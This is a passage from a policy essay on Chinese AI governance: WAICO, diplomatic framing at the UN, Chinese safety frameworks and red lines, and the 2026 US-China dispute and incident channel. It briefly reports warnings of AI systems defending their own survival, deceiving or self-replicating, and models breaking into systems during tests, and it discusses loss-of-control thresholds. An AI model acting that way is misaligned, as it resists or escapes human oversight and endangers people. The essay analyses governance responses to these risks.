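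China is more likely to gain influence through money, posts and procedure, the sources of institutional discourse power. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, and may also pay according to their level of development. The Council can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided it doesn't distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese company could fund a training programme or a standards project if the Council approved. The Secretariat will be in Shanghai, and WAICO had not settled its leadership as of July. Whoever drafts the Secretariat's papers will decide which options members see first, which may matter more than the final vote.

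Of WAICO's functions, matching supply with demand could bring China the most influence. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so Chinese companies will often be the obvious suppliers. If a ministry in Zambia buys a Chinese system, it may also adopt the standards the system was built to, even if the Council never votes on them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice.

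### Outside the UN but attached to it

WAICO differs legally from the institution China had in mind in 2023, when it supported talks within the UN framework. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN cannot give WAICO instructions, and WAICO's decisions do not bind the UN. Caixin Global (2026) sees the organisation as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure.

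UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table. That is a reason to prefer WAICO to clubs of rich countries, but a stronger reason to prefer the UN's own dialogue, which has 193 members.

Basu expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. WAICO's 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. They could put an item on the agenda and propose a text they had already agreed on, but if other countries objected, they would need many more votes to pass it. European governments coordinate their positions at the UN in a similar way, so the practice is not suspicious in itself. But it would make WAICO one of the groups that settle their positions before they reach the UN, which is in some tension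 with China's objections to "small circles".

Magliveras considers WAICO important partly because the UN's work on regulating AI has produced so little of substance. He calls the organisation a project "devised and so far executed by one state, China". Such an organisation could still be useful, but any claim to speak for the Global South has to rest on what its other members do from now on.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. On 6 November, China became the first to ratify it, through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. At a Foreign Ministry briefing three days later, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join, Xinhua reports in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The low threshold allows WAICO to start early, but Magliveras warns that its future would be in doubt if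 few other signatories ratified.

### How Chinese diplomats talk about AI

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) studied the language of this diplomacy in *Framing AI at the UN*, a policy brief from the University of Łódź in Poland. They collected 794 documents from the website of China's mission to the UN, made up of speeches in Chinese from 2024 and 2025. Using MAXQDA, a text-analysis program, they marked passages on seven themes and counted how often two themes appeared in the same passage.

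AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 marked passages, a little under 4%. Of its 412 overlaps with other themes, only seven were with hegemony and the West, or eight counting references to the United States. The researchers concluded that Chinese diplomats largely avoid the language of rivalry when discussing AI.

Seven is a small number, but hegemony was also the rarest theme overall. It therefore helps to compare each theme's share of the overlaps with its share of all passages that were not about AI, which the brief's figures make possible:

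| Theme | Share of non-AI passages | Share of overlaps with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Society | 23.9% | 8.7% |
| Security | 23.7% | 13.1% |
| Governance | 7.9% | 29.4% |
| Economy | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 1.7% |

On this comparison, hegemony comes up less often with AI than elsewhere, but a difference of about five overlaps is too small to prove much. The evidence is stronger for mentions of the United States. Adding them to the hegemony theme raises it to 7.6% of all passages, but the theme's share of the overlaps with AI barely rises, to 1.9%. Chinese diplomats evidently mention the United States fairly often at the UN, but almost never when they discuss AI.

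Governance stands out far more, coming up with AI almost four times as often as its general share would suggest, while security comes up about half as often as its own share would suggest. So in New York, Chinese diplomats present AI mainly as something countries should develop and make rules for, and give less attention to the threats in TC260's Safety Governance Framework.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło report inconsistent counts. They give 196 passages on hegemony in their text but 232 in their table, and start from 415 when they add the United States. None of these figures would overturn the result. A bigger problem is that Chinese diplomats often criticise the West without naming it. The brief quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi saying in September 2024 that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony", and Ambassador Fu Cong telling the Security Council that December that China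 opposed "small circles" and rules that a few countries impose on others. His listeners would have known whom he meant. The study therefore shows that diplomats rarely name a rival when they discuss AI, but not that they have no rival in mind.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also argue that China is deliberately ambiguous. Its diplomats repeat terms such as "fairness", "inclusiveness" and "people-centred development" without defining them, which lets very different governments agree. Their speeches leave out surveillance, cross-border data flows and enforcement.

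The vagueness is real, but counting passages cannot show that it is deliberate. Any country that wants 193 governments to accept a text has to use broad language, and the American-drafted resolution of March 2024 was also non-binding and passed by consensus. Diplomats from most countries are just as unlikely to bring up their own governments' surveillance. To show that China is unusually vague or silent, the researchers would need to analyze American, Indian or European speeches the same way.

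Ambiguity also limits what China gains. If officials in Brasília and Beijing interpret "fair" AI in a resolution differently, China has spread the term without spreading its own definition. That counts as agenda-setting, and perhaps as some discourse power, but it gives China much less control than a technical standard with a numerical requirement would.

### Sovereign AI and the Global South as a maker of norms

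The Chinese scholars Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) present "sovereign AI" as a way weaker countries could gain discourse power and do more than repeat other people's terms. The phrase usually means AI that a country can run and govern itself, using data, computing power and models it controls.

A government that rents a foreign chatbot also accepts the supplier's decisions about what the chatbot refuses to discuss, which languages it handles well and which risks the developer tests for. If the government had its own model, it could set different tests, learn from the results and bring that experience to a standards committee. This fits Zhao Kejin's view that discourse power needs a real position as well as rules and everyday use.

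Few governments can afford to train a model near the frontier, so most countries that want sovereign AI will have to adapt someone else's model. Some of the Malaysian projects that Yao and colleagues praise do this. Basu raises the possibility that a Chinese company's language model would censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever people used it. Local engineers could retrain an open-weight copy, but they would first have to notice the omission, then have the skill and computing time to correct it.

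Sovereignty over AI therefore comes in degrees. A country that stores its own data and can switch suppliers has some sovereignty, even if it has never trained a model. On this view, the best help for a small country might be funding to compare Chinese, American and European systems. Neither Beijing nor Washington has an obvious reason to provide that funding.

China has also taken the language of sovereignty to the UN. Stanciuc describes a Chinese position paper of 23 July 2026, built around "respecting digital sovereignty and promoting development for all", in which China says that countries have the right to choose their own paths in digital technology. This principle is attractive to governments worried about American pressure, and it should apply equally to governments that choose an American supplier.

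Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026) describe the Global South as a maker of norms, which is more ambitious than Lu and colleagues' complaint about having to accept developed countries' standards. This creates a difficulty for a theory centred on China, because if developing countries write the norms, some of their discourse power will come at China's expense whenever the two disagree. Scholars who want China to lead and the Global South to decide are therefore relying on such disagreements being rare.

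State media usually avoid the difficulty by treating developing countries as a single group that includes China. In *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, an article on WAICO's ratification, the *Economic Daily* (2026) says that developing countries are severely under-represented in AI governance. This is truer of Togo than of China, although some Western bodies do exclude China.

Xi's July warning about a "new historical injustice" relies on the same shared identity. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) trace the phrase to a long-standing Chinese story about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Many countries that European empires colonised can tell a similar story. But China has caught up in AI and most of them have not, so they no longer share its position despite their similar history.

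### Rules for states, or rules for state control?

Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control, whereas liberal governments are supposed to use it to protect individuals, and that China wants global norms to reflect its own system. By his account, China used to gain influence mainly by exporting networks, cameras and other equipment, along with the standards built into them. These exports add to its material power. China now also uses diplomacy to change the terms in which governments discuss AI, which makes its state-centred approach look legitimate.

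His main evidence is the history of the internet. In the 1990s China had to put up with an American-backed system of open information flows, and few governments copied its censorship. Since then, governments including India's and Indonesia's have shut down networks or blocked content. Basu says, fairly, that these controls mostly have domestic causes, but this weakens the comparison. If governments adopted censorship for their own reasons, China did not need discourse power to spread it, though it may have benefited from others doing the same.

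Basu also holds China to a standard he applies elsewhere, comparing its aims with those of the United States, which shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. He objects to the values China would spread, not simply to its pursuit of its own interests. Readers who care about freedom of expression have reason to share his objection.

The purposes and functions of WAICO, as Magliveras sets them out, include nothing about censorship or surveillance. If the agreement favours state control, it does so by leaving these practices unaddressed. The organisation's principles stress national sovereignty, so a member that used AI to track dissidents could tell critics that this was a domestic matter. SESEC reports that the Council may give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, but mentions no such status for human rights groups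 or independent scientists, who could raise the issue when governments would prefer not to.

Chinese officials reply that their approach is open to everyone. Wang Yi told the 2024 meeting on capacity-building that the world has only one system, with the UN at its core, and that AI governance should have a UN mechanism in which all countries take part. Guo made a similar offer for WAICO in November, and the WAICO agreement sets no political conditions for joining. But the Council has to approve each application, so WAICO's openness will depend partly on how the Council treats an applicant that China dislikes.

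This reply answers the charge of exclusion well, since the G7's proposed platform of democracies would keep China out, whereas France or Canada could apply to join WAICO. But Basu's charge is about the content of the rules, and admitting every government does not protect the people those governments rule. Even a rule written by all 193 UN member states could serve the police if it left surveillance to each state. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło add that the UN is a favourable venue for China because each state has one vote and there are many developing countries. That does not make the venue unfair, because a country can prefer a representative forum both on principle and because it expects to win there.

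The two sides could settle part of this dispute by drafting rules. If WAICO takes up a code for facial recognition, for example, members could require police to get a court's permission before searching a crowd. Chinese diplomats who call for a people-centred approach would then have to say whether it covers people hiding from their government. Until such rules exist, Basu's account of China's aims is reasonably inferred from how it governs at home, while the Chinese account rests mostly on who may attend.

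### What the other members want

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. That claim became outdated two months later, when 28 other countries signed the agreement, but his broader argument has held up better. He expected developing countries to deal with China, the EU and the United States at once, taking what was useful from each and avoiding ideological quarrels.

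China is offering other countries practical benefits. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that Xi used his July speech to promise developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. China will also set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system. Governments can benefit from storm warnings whatever they think of discourse power. The training offer is modest, since even if every place went to the other 37 members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year.

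Several signatories sent officials who deal with the economy or technology. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Kazakhstan a deputy prime minister who is also minister for AI, and Togo its minister of digital transformation. Iran and Sudan signed through their ambassadors in Beijing. Job titles are slight evidence of a government's motives, but the economic and technology posts fit an interest in investment and equipment better than a wish to rewrite the world order.

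Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a post-Soviet body that includes six WAICO members, was more specific. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) emphasises common technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software. The RCC hopes for "balanced rules of the game" that also suit countries still building their digital capacity. Compatible systems would help a country such as Uzbekistan combine products from several suppliers. A single set of standards from one supplier could make this harder, so members that want a choice have reason to care how WAICO coordinates standards.

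Russia differs from members such as Lesotho because it has its own AI companies and many more disputes with the West. Sytnik, a Russian specialist on BRICS, begins her commentary with the paradox that most states take part in discussing AI rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. She asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological power or widen China's sphere of influence. Her question suggests that China's partners have noticed the second possibility too. Formal equality in the Council will mean little to members that lack chips and depend on China for most of the AI technology they use.

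Other governments may prefer to stay out of WAICO and still accept the benefits. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference, and Xinhua counted him among the leaders who expressed confidence in WAICO. But Thailand was not among the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July. China offers the training to developing countries in general, so a government can send officials to Shanghai without joining WAICO.

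Washington may make it harder for countries to work with both camps. Stanciuc reports that in August the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both. Xinhua had said in July that joining WAICO would not affect a member's cooperation with others. For most members, that is probably the most valuable promise in the scheme, because a country that can still turn to American or European suppliers can bargain better with Chinese ones. Members can also leave WAICO on a year's notice, though they would still owe any unpaid contributions, and replacing the systems they had bought as members would take longer.

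## Tests of the discourse-power reading against Chinese practice

WAICO shows how China wants to write rules with other countries. How Chinese bodies treat safety norms that came from the West is a test of the argument that such norms are instruments of power. If Chinese officials and scientists saw the norms only that way, they would probably reject the content along with the authors. They would have little reason to test models for the dangers that Western laboratories list, or to draw red lines of their own.

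Adopting a norm counts against the discourse-power reading only if China has to give something up to do so. A government that cared only about influence might still sign a declaration, because signing requires little and helps it get into the next meeting. Rules written for Chinese readers are therefore better evidence than summit texts, and duties that slow Chinese companies down would be better still.

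### From Bletchley to a Chinese safety association

In the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, China and the other signatories warned of deliberate misuse of frontier AI and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had already raised the problem of control before the summit. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI includes the speech in its memo of promising signals, but because MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, the memo can't show how typical the speech was.

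Six months after Bletchley, China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments there, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul government text was binding, so the two summits offer little evidence of how much China would commit to.

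The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a more lasting commitment. Its founders launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain what CnAISDA does. CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to represent China abroad and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself.

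The institute's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while its English name puts safety first. The English version looks tailored to foreigners, and Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports the institute mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. But they also find that the institute's experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, called for attention to "existential risks" from AI in June 2025. The institute may therefore have the support of scientists who fear an accident as well as officials who want China represented in international talks.

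Singer and colleagues suggested that the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 would be an early test of the association's influence at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the association then convened a session there at which companies updated a set of voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had signed the first version in December 2024. The new version added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. The association had therefore gained a modest role at home, but that role depended on companies keeping their commitments.

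### Red lines and tests in Chinese laboratories

The framework the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published that month is closer to Western practice. It has the structure of what Zhang and colleagues call a frontier safety policy, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

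The laboratory's framework sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. To measure how close a model is to that line, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two public sets of test questions that American organisations took the lead in building. A state-backed Chinese laboratory chose these American-led tests even though Chinese analysts often warn that whoever chooses the tests gains power over everyone else.

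Chinese evaluators also look for harms that Western ones would not. Singer and colleagues report that CnAISDA's members test for advice on making dangerous chemicals and for outputs the government considers damaging to China's image, and that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. A count of Chinese "safety evaluations" would therefore overstate how much the two countries agree.

Some of the results reflect badly on Chinese models. In a November 2025 report, the state research body CAICT evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two as high risk. It worried, among other things, about how often untrained people could get complete attack code. An institute that wanted only to improve China's standing would have had little reason to publish this. DeepSeek, by contrast, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack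 skills but has not published the results.

Chinese rules still lack the most demanding part of the Western norm. Regulators require a security assessment before many public launches, but Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mainly address content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks. They recommend making tests for catastrophic risk compulsory and requiring leading developers to have frontier safety policies. California already requires large frontier developers to publish such policies, so Chinese law is less strict on this point than some Western law.

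Interest in thresholds extends to institutes close to the security services, such as CICIR, where Li Yan has called for "scientifically defined" thresholds and red lines. The minister of state security has also asked for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, though that request could cover political content as well as loss of control over models. Li Yan's call is more revealing, because asking for a scientific definition implies that some thresholds are better than others and that evidence could show a Chinese proposal to be wrong. An analyst who thought every threshold was a disguised bid for power would ask instead who gets to draw it.

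### Three comparisons of documents

Three studies compare what people in the two countries have written about AI risk.

| Study | Material | Main finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and Durgin, 2024 | Public statements by experts and officials, with no fixed sample | Experts in both countries fear loss of control | Searched only for statements that acknowledge serious risks |
| Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | 44 policy and company documents, collected in April 2024 | At least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy | About two-thirds of the documents are Chinese; relies heavily on a revoked American order |
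| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Chinese rules and voluntary commitments, compared with EU and US state rules | Frontier safety policies fit China's emergency system | Argues for the policies it examines |

Wasil and Durgin state the limits of their method. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, used the results to find further keywords such as "existential risk", and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. Because they selected for agreement that the risks exist, the study can't show how many Chinese experts disagree.

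Individual statements are still useful, especially for their dates. In 2020 Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University wrote that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could end up fighting humans. The first AI safety summit was still three years away, and a Chinese engineer had little to gain abroad from such a warning.

Wasil and Durgin also quote a 2024 TC260 document that contains both shared and local norms. It tells companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. American safety researchers would share the first concern but would probably call the second instruction censorship.

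Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic. They read each document line by line in its original language, marked passages by type of risk and method of governance, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Two of them graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not calculate how often they had agreed. They found strong overlap on transparency towards users, for example, which both a TC260 standard and an American government framework call for.

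They also left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. This makes their result harder to dismiss as diplomacy, because a government that borrowed safety language to impress foreigners would gain less by putting it into rules for domestic companies. The result still has limits. Few governments would object to telling users more about a product, so overlap on transparency is weak evidence of agreement about catastrophes. Also, one of the two databases of government texts was a report on AI safety in China by an organisation that promotes the subject.

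Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence of domestic concern. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for monitoring and prevention. An emergency plan does little to improve a country's image abroad, since its main readers are the officials who would carry it out. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, well over a year before he said much the same to foreign guests in Shanghai.

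Zhang and colleagues infer from this list that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The inference is reasonable, but the list also includes network data security, where most incidents are not catastrophes. TC260's emergency guidelines divide AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Many of these incidents would involve hacked or misused chatbots, not models that escape human control.

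### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report his prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would "require cooperation with China". But he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

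Relations were already tense. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry had called the claim groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

One stated aim of Amodei's essay was to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which retells a report in The Guardian. Even without chip restrictions, a slowdown would affect leaders and followers differently. If a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one and both start working at half speed, the Chinese developer will need 12 months to reach the point where the American one is now. With chip restrictions, it could need longer. A Chinese official could therefore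 believe everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still refuse the plan.

The *Global Times* replied on Sunday with an editorial saying the essay looked like a proposal for global AI security but was really "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". On Monday Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Of the two, only Guo spoke for the government. "Fearmongering" suggests exaggeration, but Guo did not say which danger he thought Amodei had exaggerated.

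TC260 released version 3.0 of its Safety Governance Framework on the same Monday. The timing was a coincidence, since a new version comes out every September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee presented this one at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. The document is too long to have been written over a weekend as an answer to Amodei. This makes it better evidence of what Chinese regulators think, because the committee was not trying to win that argument.

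In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is showing signs of speeding up its own development by improving itself, and that people need to watch whether it will move beyond human foresight and control. This is close to the fear behind calls for a slowdown. But TC260 also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, which rules out slowing down as a general policy. The News International quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI safety, saying there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. That common ground is mostly about the danger rather than the remedy.

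Late that evening the *Global Times* published a longer article, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). It cited Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability. The newspaper relied on American companies' warnings while attacking the head of one of them. It presented the American failures as signs of a shared danger, though they are also a convenient subject for a Chinese newspaper. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the paper that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". He was objecting to the terms of Amodei's plan, and someone who shared all of Amodei's fears could make the same objection.

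The proposal also had little support from the government it was meant to favour. President Trump called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese commentators who treated the essay as American strategy were therefore describing a plan that Trump had just dismissed, although he agreed with Amodei about staying ahead of China.

Other Chinese figures wanted talks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, telling a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power.

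### What the two governments agreed

Within two weeks the governments had agreed on a limited answer. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met as planned during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

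The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" each time. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

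Trump had tried to rename AI "SI", a clear bid for discourse power. The Chinese side ignored the new name but accepted the channel. Beijing did not need to win the argument over the name before cooperating. The dispute was also easy to leave unresolved, because nobody's duties depended on which name was used for the incidents.

A more serious question is what counts as an incident, which Berkowitz notes the governments had not settled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, says the two sides must first agree what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It also asks for rules on how quickly each side must report, what it must share and what happens if it fails to. The blogger Wang Zhiyuan, writing on Huxiu, sees the unresolved issue as the power to define, meaning who decides that a threat is serious and whether one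 country could set the threshold alone. Neither speaks for the government, but both raise a practical problem. If Washington alone defined an incident, it could demand reports about Chinese models and keep quiet about similar events at home.

Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would involve China in a subject that the network of safety institutes had so far discussed without it. The article also says Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

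Rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a US agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" (小圈子), according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the United States also introduced new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the leaders' next meeting.

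Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China was therefore asking for more cooperation on safety rules than the United States was, the opposite of what one would expect if such rules mainly served the United States against China.

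The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation.

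### Three explanations

At least three explanations are possible for why Chinese bodies accept some safety norms and attack others. They may be borrowing the language of safety to gain standing abroad. They may sincerely agree about the risks. Or they may object to a norm's sponsor and the terms attached to the norm, but not to the norm itself.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
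|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical borrowing | Safety language mainly for foreigners; few duties at home | CnAISDA's focus on representing China abroad | The domestic emergency plan; warnings from before the summits |
| Real agreement on risk | Tests and limits that burden Chinese developers | CAICT's poor marks for Chinese models | No compulsory tests for catastrophic risks |
| Rejection of the sponsor, not the norm | Refusal of a rival's terms; acceptance of the same safeguard on equal ones | The replies to Amodei and the release of the Framework on the same day | China signed at British-led Bletchley and accepted an American incident channel |

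Tactical borrowing is the only explanation compatible with the view that Chinese bodies see nothing in safety norms but power. It explains the association's English name well, but it is much worse at explaining a 2020 warning and documents with little foreign audience, such as the emergency plan. A defender could point out that foreigners study Chinese domestic rules closely and that TC260 publishes its Framework with a full English translation. The Framework does have a foreign audience, but that would be an odd explanation for why a Politburo session discussed emergency response.

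Real agreement on AI safety explains the conduct of China's laboratories and scientists better than that of the state as a whole. The main evidence against the state's sincerity is that Beijing has not required its leading developers to test for catastrophic risks. But Washington's tests of frontier models have also been largely voluntary, and few Chinese critics would accept that as proof that every American official is insincere. Governments that fear an accident may still fear falling behind more. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called competition between countries "reckless" and warned that it would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, but China kept competing, as did other countries.

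The third explanation accounts for September 2026 best, but it needs a correction. Beijing attacked Amodei's proposal and accepted Bessent's, and both men are American, so the sponsor's nationality can't explain the difference. Amodei's plan would have kept China behind, while Bessent's channel treated the two countries alike and left chips out. Beijing seems to object to unequal terms, which is also what Li and Li complained of in *China Daily* and what Mao Ning meant by "small circles".

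Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two proposals involved very different commitments. A telephone line costs almost nothing, while a slowdown could cost billions of dollars and mean giving up a chance to take the lead. Beijing might have refused any slowdown, however fair. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that it won't put at risk, and TC260's "first priority" suggests the same. Testing this would require offering China a slowdown that bound both countries equally and lifted the chip restrictions. If Beijing accepted, that would show its objection in September was to the terms, while a refusal would show that it rejected the norm as well as the sponsor.

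The explanations can also be true of different people. Andrew Yao may worry about deception by AI systems, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson may care mainly about equal treatment, and an official who funds a delegation to Paris may want China to look responsible. Evidence about one person's motives is weak evidence about the others'. A ministry's angry reply and a standards committee's list of risks could therefore appear on the same day and both be sincere.

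Outsiders could eventually distinguish between these explanations if they learn how the two governments use the incident channel. If Chinese officials use the language of safety without sharing the fear behind it, they would ask about American accidents and say little about Chinese ones. If they do share the fear, they would quickly report a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, even when it embarrassed a national champion. And if their real objection is to unequal terms, their reporting should depend on whether both countries had agreed on the definition of an incident and whether Washington was reporting its own incidents.
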